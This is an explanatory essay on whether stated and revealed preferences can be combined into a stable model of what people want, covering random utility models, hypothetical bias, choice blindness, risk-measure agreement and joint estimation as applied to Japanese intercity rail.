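# Can Stated and Revealed Preferences Be Combined into a Stable Model of What People Want?

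## What stated and revealed preferences are, and what a stable model would be

A woman tells a survey interviewer that she wants to quit smoking, but she buys a packet of cigarettes every day. Her answer is a stated preference, which is what a person says she wants or would choose in a survey, a rating or a hypothetical choice. A revealed preference is what an observer infers she wants from what she does, in this case her daily purchase. Economists, planners and marketers use both kinds of evidence to estimate what people want, for example how many commuters would ride a new train line or how much people value a forest that nobody sells. Since about 1990, economists have also fitted single models to both kinds of data, hoping that each would correct the other.

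A model based only on this woman's purchases would rank smoking above quitting and disregard what she said in the interview, while a model based only on her words would fail to predict that she will buy cigarettes tomorrow. A model that uses both has to explain how they fit together, and at least two explanations are consistent with everything she has said and done so far. She may want to quit but give in to her craving at the shop, or she may like smoking and have given the interviewer the respectable answer. Offering her a pill that removes the craving would distinguish between these explanations, because she would take it only if she wanted to quit.

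### Orderings, utility and a short history

A preference ordering ranks options from better to worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* sets out two conditions that decision theorists usually place on it, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that for any options A and B, the person holds A to be at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. When both hold over a finite set of options, an analyst can assign each option a number u, called its utility, so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. Only the order of these numbers matters, so scores of 3, 2, 1 and scores of 300, 2, 1 describe the same preferences.

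People's rankings may not be complete. When a ranking has a gap, there may be one correct way to fill it, which reflection or better observation would uncover. There may be several possible ways, in which case the ranking is open until something settles it. Or there may be none, as in the encyclopedia's example of a person who cannot say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. People will give an answer on a survey or in a shop in all three cases, but only in the first was there already a ranking to find.

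In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on choices alone, without utility, which many economists then thought unmeasurable. His proposal needed one restriction, now known as the weak axiom, that someone who picks one batch of goods when she could have had another does not also pick the second when she could have had the first. The philosopher Francesco Guala points out in *Preferences* that the phrase "revealed preference" came only in 1948. Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom to chains of choices in 1950, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of observed choices. Beck (2024) remarks in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that economists who had set out to eliminate utility ended up with tools for deriving it.

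Sensible people can violate the weak axiom. Suppose a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home. On the next visit, the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home. Tea and going home were options both times, but the visitor's choice between them reversed. The reversal is reasonable because the visitor learned something about the friend from the offer of cocaine.

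Survey methods are slightly older than Samuelson's axiom. In 1931 the psychologist Leon Thurstone described to the Econometric Society an experiment in which people said how many pairs of shoes, together with six hats, would be as good as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train (2019) report in *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* that Harold Hotelling and Ragnar Frisch objected at the meeting, and that in 1942 Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman dismissed the idea of learning about market demand from experiments. For about forty years economists made no systematic use of stated preferences in demand analysis.

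Market researchers revived the idea with conjoint analysis, in which people judge hypothetical products described by price and other attributes. Early versions asked for ratings and rankings, and forecast demand poorly. From 1983 a newer version asked people to pick one product from a menu, much as they would in a shop, so that analysts could analyze the answers with the same statistical methods as real purchases. Environmental economists had meanwhile developed contingent valuation, which asks people to put a value on something that has no market. Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed it in 1947, and Robert Davis applied it to the Maine woods in a 1963 thesis. A firm can check a conjoint forecast of paper-towel sales against actual sales, but Ben-Akiva and colleagues note that contingent valuation usually has no market outcome to check against.

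### Choice with noise

People who face the same two options twice do not always choose the same one, and two people who look identical in the data often choose differently. The random utility model makes room for this. It splits the utility of option i into two parts:

U_i = V_i + ε_i

V is the systematic part, which the analyst calculates from things like price and travel time. The noise term ε covers whatever the analyst did not measure, along with any wobble in the person. The person picks the option with the highest U. Since the analyst cannot see ε, the model yields probabilities. If the noise terms are independent and all follow one particular curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probabilities take the logit form:

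P(i) = exp(μV_i) / Σ_j exp(μV_j)

Here μ is the scale parameter, which is high when there is little noise and low when there is a lot.

With invented numbers, let the smoker's V for each product be her enjoyment score minus 0.2 times the price in dollars. Cigarettes score 3 for enjoyment and cost $10, so V = 1. Nicotine gum scores 2 and also costs $10, so V = 0. With μ = 1, the probability that she buys cigarettes is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A $5 tax on cigarettes lowers their V to 0 and the probability to 50%. The model can thus predict her choice at a price she has never faced, which is the main reason for building such models.

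The scale parameter, μ, matters as much as the tastes. With the original prices, she buys cigarettes 52% of the time if μ = 0.1 and 99% of the time if μ = 5. According to a teaching note from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, all options become equally likely as μ approaches zero, and the probability of choosing the option with the highest V approaches 1 as μ grows without bound. Researchers can't estimate μ separately from a single data set, because doubling every V and halving μ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This does no harm with one data set, but when a survey and a purchase record differ in how noisy they are, accounting for that difference is one of the first things a combined model has to do.

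The probabilities can also describe a population. Daniel McFadden, who turned the idea into a practical method, explained in the transport magazine ACCESS that tastes vary across a population and that each person has a tipping point at which a change in cost makes her switch. On this reading, 73% is the share of similar smokers who buy cigarettes, and each smoker may be perfectly consistent. A model can therefore predict a group's choices accurately while providing little information about any one member.

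### What "stable" can mean

A model is stable across methods if asking people and watching them lead to the same answer. For the smoker, they lead to different answers. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, because both methods can share an error. For example, someone who wrongly believes that one brand is safer will praise it in the survey and buy it in the shop.

Stability over time is a different property, and the smoker's choices have it, since the smoker has made the same purchase every morning for years. Other preferences change faster. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* analysed choices between snacks and found that the value people placed on each snack drifted within a single session. The drifting values predicted choices and response times better than the values the participants had stated. The response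 times are stronger evidence than the choices, because an algorithm that infers values from choices should fit those choices well. If the finding holds more widely, some of what the random utility model counts as ε is actually change in V. The finding is about snacks, though, and appetite for crisps may well change faster than views about quitting smoking.

The hardest test is correct prediction under new conditions, such as options, places, times or prices outside the range of the data. Economists often define their task this way. They fit a utility function to choices from the menus they have observed, then maximise it over menus they have not. McFadden's best-known case is BART, the rail system of the San Francisco Bay Area. His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed them again in 1975, once the trains were running. As McFadden reported in ACCESS (2002), the model predicted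 that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, close to the actual 6.2%, while the official forecast had been about 15%. The model was less accurate for buses, at 14.9% against an actual 12.2%, and for people driving alone, at 55.8% against 59.9%. It still succeeded with an unfamiliar option because it described a train by attributes, such as cost, that commuters already weighed when choosing between cars and buses.

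What an analyst can infer from a choice depends on how the options are described. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, imagines someone who takes an apple when she could have had a banana. She may like apples better, she may have wanted to leave the banana for a friend, or she may always take whatever is on the left. An analyst who includes all such details in the option ("an apple, on the left, on a Monday in Paris") will never see the same option twice and can predict nothing, while one who writes only "apple" may predict the wrong thing next time. Schwarz knows of no good general solution. For forecasting, at least, trial and error can help, because a description is good enough if predictions based on it keep coming true in situations the model wasn't fitted to.

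### Predicting a person and serving her

The smoker's purchase record predicts almost perfectly what she will buy tomorrow, but it is a poor guide for a doctor, or for a legislator deciding whether a cigarette tax would help her or just take her money. Her stated wish to quit is a better guide to what is good for her, but it predicts her purchases less well. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1977 that people choose out of habit, tradition and moral commitment as well as concern for their own welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from this that preferences can be the basis of choice or judgements of welfare, but apparently not both at once. What a person wants may also differ from what is good for her, so even a perfect record of the smoker's wants might not be enough for the doctor to work out what is good for her.

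*Stating the revealed preferences of choice* (Hawkins, 2025) gives an example from housing. In many North American cities, most homes on offer are detached houses, so a model fitted to sales will correctly predict that households buy them. But the sales data do not show whether those households would have preferred another kind of home, because few sellers offered one. Hawkins concludes that revealed preference data do not deserve their reputation as the gold standard, and that planners need both stated and revealed preference data.

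Only the forecast has an obvious test. Ben-Akiva and colleagues judge any method of eliciting preferences by market prediction and valuation, though they allow that work on psychological or neurological measures of well-being may eventually succeed. The risk is that an analyst validates a model on sales and then uses it to decide what people deserve to get, which the sales data did not test.

### What a preference is

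Whether people have stable preferences depends partly on what a preference is. On the behavioural account, a preference is a pattern of choice. Clarke (2016) defends a careful version of this view in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*. In one example, Eve would choose lobster whenever it is on the menu, and steak whenever there is steak but no lobster. When an economist writes that Eve prefers lobster to steak and steak to salad, this is shorthand for her pattern of choice, including choices she would make in situations that never arise. Clarke grants that preferences in the everyday sense are more than this.

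If a preference is only a pattern of behaviour, the smoker has one pattern at the counter and another in interviews, and no further fact decides between them. The account also gives no reason to expect a pattern to last. Beck mentions an argument by Luigino Bruni and Robert Sugden that behaviourist economists lose their grounds for assuming stable, context-independent preferences, but sets it aside because the recent debate has not taken it up. That argument matters most for the question of stability. An economist can correctly reply that patterns often persist, but the evidence for this has to come from outside the definition of a preference.

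Mentalists hold that preferences are real mental states behind people's choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, treat them as real in the way electrons are. One argument for looking beyond behaviour is that choices also depend on beliefs. In Guala's example, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but goes to Bella Napoli because he thinks Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he likes it better. The two men make the same choice but have opposite preferences, so we can't infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. Another argument is that if preferring just is choosing, "she chose it because she preferred it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, answers that behavioural preferences can explain well when many different mechanisms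 would produce the same pattern of choices.

If the mentalists are right, it makes sense to combine the data, because what people say and what they buy are two imperfect measures of the same preferences, and a good average of them is more accurate than either alone. But the smoker may have both a craving to smoke and a resolution to quit, which are both real mental states, and no single ranking that contains them.

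Guala rejects both accounts and treats preferences as dispositions, like the fragility of a vase, that depend on beliefs and can have different causes. For example, Tony falls ill after eating pepperoni pizza and refuses it the next three times someone offers it. He refuses the first time because the thought of it nauseates him, the second because he remembers the illness, and the third out of habit. Tony's preference is the same each time, so a preference can be stable while the mechanisms that produce it change. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify a preference with a single signal in the brain.

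Guala also holds that dispositions need some stable features to support generalisations, and that knowing their causes usually helps in modelling them. Suppose Tony learns that spoiled milk, not pepperoni, made him ill. He will probably start eating pepperoni again if he was avoiding it by deliberation, but he may not if he was avoiding it by habit. His past refusals look the same either way, so an observer needs to know the mechanism to predict what he will do next. Of these accounts, the dispositional one leaves the most to be settled by evidence, since it allows a preference to hold over a wide range of circumstances or a very narrow one.

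### The claim under examination

Critics of combined models, several of whom write about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people want), argue roughly that combining stated and revealed preferences repairs the known errors of each only by adding epicycles, corrections that save the fit but predict nothing beyond the data that prompted them. Such a model fails when conditions change, they argue, so researchers should identify preferences by other means. Much of the argument comes from *Why we need a theory of human values*, an essay by the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong. It compares the ways of measuring values to barometers and wind gauges in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms, where the instruments agree until some other weather arrives. People then correct the methods by judgement, and later have to correct those corrections. Armstrong's remedy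 is a better theoretical definition of human values. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), by Gordon Worley, is the clearest example of turning to other means. It treats preferences as regularities that mostly come after decisions and looks for values among the inputs to decisions. Worley's best guess is that those inputs are valence, the felt goodness or badness of an experience, and that finding them is a job for neuroscience.

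## Where each kind of data goes wrong

Critics and defenders of combined models agree that what people say and what they do can both be misleading. They disagree about whether a model can correct the errors. That depends on how large the errors are and whether stated and revealed data contain the same kinds of errors.

### Errors in what people say

The best-measured error in stated data is hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do. To measure it, an experimenter might ask one group what they would pay for a mug and sell identical mugs to another group for real money. If the answers average $20 and the payments average $10, people overstated what they would pay by a factor of two.

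Estimates of how much people typically overstate what they would pay vary widely. John List and Craig Gallet published an early meta-analysis in 2001, and a few years later the common belief was that people overstate by a factor of two or three. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covered 28 studies that used the same method for hypothetical and actual values, and found a median ratio of only 1.35. A few very large ratios made the average higher. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covered 131 studies, and a university press release about it was titled *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018). *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* also found a factor of two, using 462 observations from 87 studies. For ordinary consumer goods, *Accurately measuring willingness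 to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) found a factor of about 1.2 across 77 studies.

The bias in survey answers differs too much from one field to another for analysts to correct it by dividing every answer by two. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 articles that compared hypothetical choices with real or more realistic ones. Seven of the ten health studies found little or no bias, while twelve of the fourteen transport studies found significant bias. Study design may explain part of the contrast. All the health studies compared the same people's hypothetical and real choices, and some evidence from environmental economics suggests that people who make both kinds of choice try to look consistent.

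In transport, by contrast, stated values are often too low. Drivers' real decisions about paying a toll to avoid congestion implied a much higher value of time than their survey answers did. In a laboratory experiment on unexpected waiting, the hypothetical value of time was 70% of the real one, though the two settings differed only in whether the choices had consequences. Doubling the stated values would have brought them closer to the real ones than halving them.

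The bias also affects some parts of an answer more than others. Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people greatly overstated how likely they were to buy a beef steak at all, but showed no significant bias in how much extra they would pay for one kind of steak over another. An experiment on salmon had the same result. People seem to find it easy to say yes to a purchase that costs them nothing, which inflates the appeal of every option by a similar amount and leaves comparisons between options roughly intact. This is probably the most encouraging finding about surveys for anyone hoping to combine data.

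Some respondents misreport on purpose. A woman who wants a new park and expects other people's taxes to pay for it has a reason to exaggerate how much she values it. Researchers have observed deliberate misreporting in experiments that assign a cash payoff to each option, which lets them know which option each participant should prefer. Some field experiments suggest that people answer truthfully about public goods if they think their answers have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. These findings are compatible because whether influence makes people honest depends on the rules. Nobody gains by voting against her own wish in a yes-or-no vote on a single park, but if three parks are on the ballot, a supporter of the least popular one may do better by voting for her second choice.

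Other respondents want to look good, to the interviewer or to themselves. Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter compared hypothetical and real payments for a contribution to a wildlife campaign and for a voucher for the participant's own use. They found significant bias only for the campaign. They also warned that the real contributions might be biased, since a person who gives money in front of an experimenter may be paying partly for the feeling of having done something good. If so, using real money reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

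Even people who answer honestly and aren't trying to impress anyone may not know what they would do. In a study of food choices that Haghani and colleagues cite, information about health risks had more influence on hypothetical choices, while information about taste had more influence when people had to buy and eat the food. Someone filling in a questionnaire isn't hungry for the food it describes, and may have to guess how much taste will matter to her later.

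Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, studied a decision with higher stakes, whether to work when in poor health. A 2016 survey asked Americans under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years under different assumptions about their health, and a 2018 survey recorded their actual health and work. Their stated answers implied that poor health would raise the probability of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effect estimated from their actual choices was smaller and varied considerably with age. People may have imagined poor health as worse than it turned out to be, or underestimated how much they would need the wages.

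Researchers can also survey the wrong decision-maker. Franceschinis, Scarpa and colleagues (2025), in *Individual preferences for food items within couples*, had the members of 90 couples choose cheeses separately in a hypothetical web survey, then had each couple buy cheese together with real money. The joint purchases followed a substantively different decision process from the individual answers. Each partner could have described their own tastes accurately without knowing what the two would agree to buy.

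### Errors in what people do

Real choices have consequences, so people have less reason to exaggerate or pose. But analysts can only observe choices among the options people had. North American cities lack alternatives to detached houses, for example, and nobody can yet ride a proposed metro line.

A second difficulty arises when attributes always vary together. Suppose that on every existing route into a city, each extra dollar on the fare saves ten minutes, so that a free bus takes 60 minutes, a $1 bus takes 50, and so on. Let the systematic utility of a route be

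V = −a × fare − b × minutes

Since minutes = 60 − 10 × fare on every route, this becomes

V = −(a − 10b) × fare − 60b

The last term is the same for all routes, so it has no effect on choices. However many commuters the analyst observes, she can estimate only the combination a − 10b. If it comes to 0.5, a could be 0.6 and b 0.01, which means that commuters value an hour at $1, or a could be 3 and b 0.25, which means that they value it at $5. Both pairs of values give the same predictions for every existing route. But if the city adds a service that is ten minutes faster than an existing one at the same fare, the predictions differ. With the scale parameter set to 1, the share of riders choosing the faster of those two services would be 52% under the first pair and 92% under the second.

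If fares and travel times move together in records of real trips, collecting more of those records won't separate their effects on people's choices. A survey can help because the experimenter can describe a fast, cheap bus whether or not one exists.

Unobserved differences cause a related error. Economists often use the higher wages that dangerous jobs pay to estimate how people trade money against safety. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, point out that dangerous jobs also differ from safe ones in ways the analyst hasn't measured, so some of the extra pay may compensate for something else, such as noise or night shifts. The people who take these jobs are also unusual. If they mind danger less than most people do, their wages show only what it takes to recruit them, and a government that used the figure to set safety standards for everyone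 would undervalue safety.

The retirement study had this problem too. A trait such as health consciousness might affect both a person's health at 63 and her wish to stop working. Comparing healthy and sick people would then mix up the effect of illness with the effect of the trait. When Méango and colleagues used the survey answers to adjust for such traits, the result stayed close to the estimate from actual choices alone. If the survey answers did capture the relevant traits, hypothetical bias was the bigger error in this study, though it might well not be in another data set.

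A false belief can distort the inference even when the analyst has measured everything else. Suppose a worker accepts an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. An analyst who assumes the worker knows the risk will infer that she accepts risk at a rate of $10 million per expected death. If she believes the risk is 1 in 1,000, the rate she has accepted is $1 million. People judge small changes in risk badly, as Abdel Haq and colleagues note, so errors of this size are plausible.

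Finally, people do things they regard as mistakes. Someone may think life is priceless and still forget her seatbelt, and a smoker may buy cigarettes while wishing she didn't. A record of choices doesn't show which ones the person regards as mistakes, so the analyst has to make an assumption about which to discount.

### Clicks and wishes on Twitter

Social media companies have a lot of revealed preference data, and they use it every time someone opens a feed. In early 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or spending at least two minutes on it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this ranking gave users what they said they wanted.

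The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each user, without letting the user see them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then went through both sets, mixed in random order, and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The recent tweets served as a baseline, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

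Overall, users rated the tweets from the engagement ranking slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranking also selected angrier tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Their behaviour therefore suggests that users prefer the engagement ranking, even though they say they would rather not see the political tweets it selects.

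One explanation is that anger catches people's attention before they have decided whether they want to give it. Another is that users like reading angry political tweets and were embarrassed to tell a researcher. In a further analysis, Milli and colleagues built each user a new feed from the ten tweets that user had rated highest out of roughly twenty. This feed contained less anger and less hostility between political groups, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Users who were only trying to seem respectable would presumably have rated those low as well, so I don't think embarrassment is the whole explanation. The result is also a reason not to simply replace clicks with ratings, because a feed that follows people's stated wishes may show them less of what their opponents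 think.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American X users. They describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold, and trace the feed's mismatch with those values to tensions in the engagement itself.

### Errors that both kinds of data share

The errors described so far are mostly specific to either stated or revealed preferences. Some experiments suggest a deeper problem, that the preference itself depends on how someone asks about it.

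In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people's preferences between gambles can reverse. Given a bet with a 95% chance of winning $4 and another with a 30% chance of winning $16, many people choose the safer bet but ask a higher price for the riskier one when selling each separately. Choosing seems to draw attention to the chance of winning, and pricing to the size of the prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino, so hypothetical bias doesn't explain it, and people's real choices and real selling prices can reveal opposite rankings of the same bets.

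The problem extends beyond a few cleverly designed pairs of bets. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) collected 812 estimates from 166 papers and found systematic violations of procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of eliciting a preference should give the same answer.

Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when they need one, using whatever the situation brings to mind, instead of looking up a ranking they already have. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) provided a famous example. They had people consider the last two digits of their social security number as a price for goods such as a bottle of wine, and then state the most they would pay. People with higher digits offered more, but people still offered more for a better bottle than for a worse one. Ariely and his colleagues called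 this combination of arbitrary prices and orderly rankings coherent arbitrariness.

In later replications, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only weak anchoring, and Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) also found a weaker effect than the original. Social security digits are therefore poor evidence that prices in general are arbitrary. Experiments on pain suggest the same conclusion as the original study, using different evidence. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes how people consistently pay more to avoid a worse pain than a milder one, but may pay 20p to avoid a pain and 40p to avoid the same pain a few minutes later, depending on the other pains and the amount of cash in the experiment.

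Johansson and colleagues are better known for their work on choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain her choice. Most people didn't notice the switch. Some praised features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. At a supermarket stand, shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches between jams or teas they had just sampled.

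The false feedback also changed what people chose next. When participants saw the same pairs of faces again, they picked their original favourite 93% of the time if there had been no switch, but only 56% of the time, close to chance, if there had. Since they chose so consistently without a switch, most of these preferences were not random to begin with. Their ratings changed as well.

It is harder to say how far this extends beyond faces and jam. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, researchers secretly altered people's answers to a twelve-question political survey so that the total favoured the opposing coalition. Participants noticed only about 20% of the altered answers, and 10% of participants switched their voting intention from one coalition to the other. But the researchers asked about voting intentions on the spot and did not observe votes. Johansson and colleagues themselves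 quote the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson, who thinks preferences created by such effects often have little influence on later decisions.

Participants' statements and choices shifted together, which matters for combined models. An analyst who arrived after the card trick would have found that a participant's explanation, rating and next choice roughly agreed, and might have concluded from this that she had measured something stable.

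### How well the two kinds of measure agree

Researchers have compared stated and revealed measures most thoroughly for risk preference. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports a study in which 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spent a full day completing 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questions about how willing people were to take risks, and others were about how often they smoked, gambled or did other risky things. The rest were laboratory tasks, most of them with money at stake, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst. Six months later, 109 participants repeated the tests.

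*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. Its reliability figure is the share of differences between people that is not due to random error.

| Kind of measure | Retest correlation, Frey and colleagues | Reliability, Bagaïni and colleagues | Average correlation within the same kind, Bagaïni and colleagues |
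|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Self-reported risky activities | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Laboratory tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The tasks with real money were the least stable, though economists who distrust surveys might expect them to do best. Their results were also almost unrelated to people's self-ratings. Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.06 between the two, and in the larger data set the correlations between different kinds of measure were around 0.1 or lower.

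Noise accounts for some of this. If errors are random, the correlation between two measures of the same trait cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For self-ratings and tasks in the pooled data, that limit is √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39, and the observed correlations are far below it. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, so the measures probably capture different things.

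Frey and colleagues suggest that people construct their preferences afresh in each task, in response to its format and instructions. They also consider whether the stakes were too small for people to care. The self-ratings, by contrast, could be stable because people hold on to a mistaken image of themselves. But research on impulsivity has found that self-reports correlate at about 0.5 with the reports of people who know the person, compared with about 0.1 for laboratory tasks.

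Inflating a balloon on a screen is an unusual kind of behaviour, so these results don't show that only self-ratings, and not behaviour in general, predict how people live. Self-reported activities are in some ways closer to what economists mean by revealed preference. In the Basel and Berlin data, those activities correlated at 0.13 with self-ratings and 0.03 with the tasks. Even the higher correlation is weak, partly because activities depend on opportunity as well as appetite for risk. For example, a person without a car can't drive recklessly, even if she would enjoy it.

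Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor of risk preference with a retest correlation of 0.85, but it explained little or none of the variation in the laboratory tasks. So some part of people's attitude to risk is stable, but averaging it with their lottery choices would mostly add noise.

### Which errors combining removes

A little algebra shows what an average can do. Let T be the amount a good is really worth to someone, supposing there is such an amount. Let c be an error that affects both sources, and let s and r be errors that affect only the stated and only the revealed value:

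stated value = T + c + s

revealed value = T + c + r

average = T + c + (s + r)/2

If s and r are independent random errors of similar size, averaging typically leaves an error about 30% smaller than either alone. If they are systematic, averaging removes them only when they happen to point in opposite directions. A combined model can do better by using each source for what it measures well. For example, it can take the trade-offs between steaks from a survey and the total number sold from shop data.

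Neither method removes c, the error that the survey and sales data share. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth $10 to a woman, and an anchor adds $5 to any price she has in mind. In a survey, hypothetical bias adds another $4, so she says $19. In the shop, a false belief that the wine is sour takes off $4, so she will pay at most $11. Averaging the two figures cancels the hypothetical bias and the false belief, but the result, $15, is still $5 too high. Comparing them shows a gap of $8 but doesn't reveal the anchor, which raised both equally. To detect it, an analyst would have to change the anchor and see whether the prices moved.

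## How the two kinds of data are combined in one model

Analysts usually combine stated and revealed data by fitting one model to both, rather than averaging a survey figure with a market figure. They assume that the same tastes drive both sets of choices and look for the tastes that best explain all the choices together, while letting the survey and the market differ in a few specified ways. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa published the standard method in 1990 to study how people choose between ways of travelling, and transport researchers still use it.

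### The joint estimator

The method uses one random utility model for each kind of data. The utility of option i is

real choice: U_i = βx_i + αw_i + ε_i

survey answer: U_i = βx_i + γz_i + η_i

Here x stands for the attributes that appear in both kinds of data, such as cost and travel time, and β stands for the weights people give them, known as taste coefficients. The terms αw and γz cover factors that matter in only one of the two settings, and ε and η are noise.

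Using the same β in both lines means assuming that a commuter who would pay $5 in a survey to save an hour would pay the same on a real journey. This assumption lets the survey supply information that real trips lack. In the earlier example of a city where each extra dollar on the fare saved ten minutes, records of real trips could show only that a − 10b was 0.5, where a was the weight on a dollar and b the weight on a minute. Suppose a survey that varies fares and times independently shows that commuters value an hour at $5. A minute then matters one-twelfth as much as a dollar, so a = 12b. Combining the two equations gives b = 0.25 and a = 3.

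The terms that the two models do not share usually include a separate constant for each option in each data set. In the real-choice data, the constant for trains captures everything about trains that the analyst didn't measure, such as the chance to read. In the survey data, it can also absorb bias. If respondents are too ready to say they would take the train, regardless of price or travel time, the separate constant absorbs that bias without distorting the estimated trade-off between time and money. The steak and salmon experiments described earlier found roughly this pattern. A constant can't correct bias in the trade-off itself. If hypothetical dollars feel less real to people than hypothetical minutes, the survey will understate the weight on money and bias the estimate of β.

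The scale parameter accounts for differences in noise between the two data sets. Suppose an analyst fits them separately. Real trips give weights of −0.4 per dollar and −0.04 per minute, while the survey gives −0.2 and −0.02. Both pairs imply that an hour is worth $6, but the survey weights are half as large. Extra noise would have this effect, because noisier choosers respond less predictably to any difference between options. The joint model therefore multiplies the systematic utility V on the survey side by its own μ, which would be 0.5 in this case. A value below 1 means that the survey answers are noisier than the real choices. Researchers can fix the scale at 1 for the real choices and estimate it for the survey, because the two data sets share coefficients whose sizes can be compared.

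To fit the model, a computer searches for the values of α, β, γ and μ that maximise the log-likelihood. This is the sum, over every choice in both data sets, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person picked:

log L(α, β, γ, μ) = Σ_real log P(chosen option) + Σ_survey log P(chosen option)

The coefficients α affect only the first sum, and γ and μ only the second, while β has to fit the data in both. The formula gives no priority to real choices, so a large survey will pull β towards the value that best fits the survey data, even if the analyst trusts the market data more.

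To forecast, the analyst uses the real-choice model and drops the survey's constants, since the aim is to predict what people will actually do. But if a new service appears only in the survey, its coefficient has to come from there. The survey's biases and the service's true appeal are both in γz, and the analyst has to judge, without help from the data, which terms to discard as bias and which to keep as preference.

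### Better trains in Japan

In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada (1991) applied the method to a Japanese corridor where a journey took two to three hours by rail and four to six by bus or car. Four of the 26 daily trains had high-grade carriages, which cost no more than ordinary ones and were always full. The operator wanted to know how many new passengers it would attract by upgrading more trains, but it could not work this out from records of existing trips.

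The researchers surveyed rail, bus and car passengers about their current trip and asked them to rank the three ways of travelling under several scenarios. Bus and car passengers considered the existing service, an increase to 13 high-grade trains a day, trains 10% faster, and both improvements together. The researchers excluded people who said they had no other way to travel, which left 255 real choices. They used only the 434 rankings from bus and car passengers and counted the top-ranked option as the choice. The table gives their main estimates, with cost in thousands of yen and time in hours.

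| | Real trips | Survey answers | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | −0.402 | −0.336 | −0.294 |
| Additional weight on cost for business trips | 0.102 | −0.551 | −0.187 |
| Main travel time, business trips | −0.458 | −0.370 | −0.270 |
| Time to and from the station or stop, business trips | −0.973 | 0.232 | −0.143 |
| More high-grade trains | not estimated | 0.702 | 0.520 |
| Value of an hour, business trips | about 1,500 yen | about 400 yen | about 560 yen |
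| Log-likelihood | −149.25 | −271.18 | −427.59 |
| Number of coefficients, including constants and scale | 6 | 7 | 10 |

The value of an hour is the weight on time divided by the weight on cost. For business trips, the weight on cost is the sum of the first two rows, so the real trips give 0.458 / 0.300, or about 1,500 yen. The weights on travel time are fairly close in the two sources, and most of the gap between this figure and the survey's 400 yen comes from the weights on cost. Business travellers appear slightly less sensitive to cost than other people in the real trips and much more sensitive in the survey.

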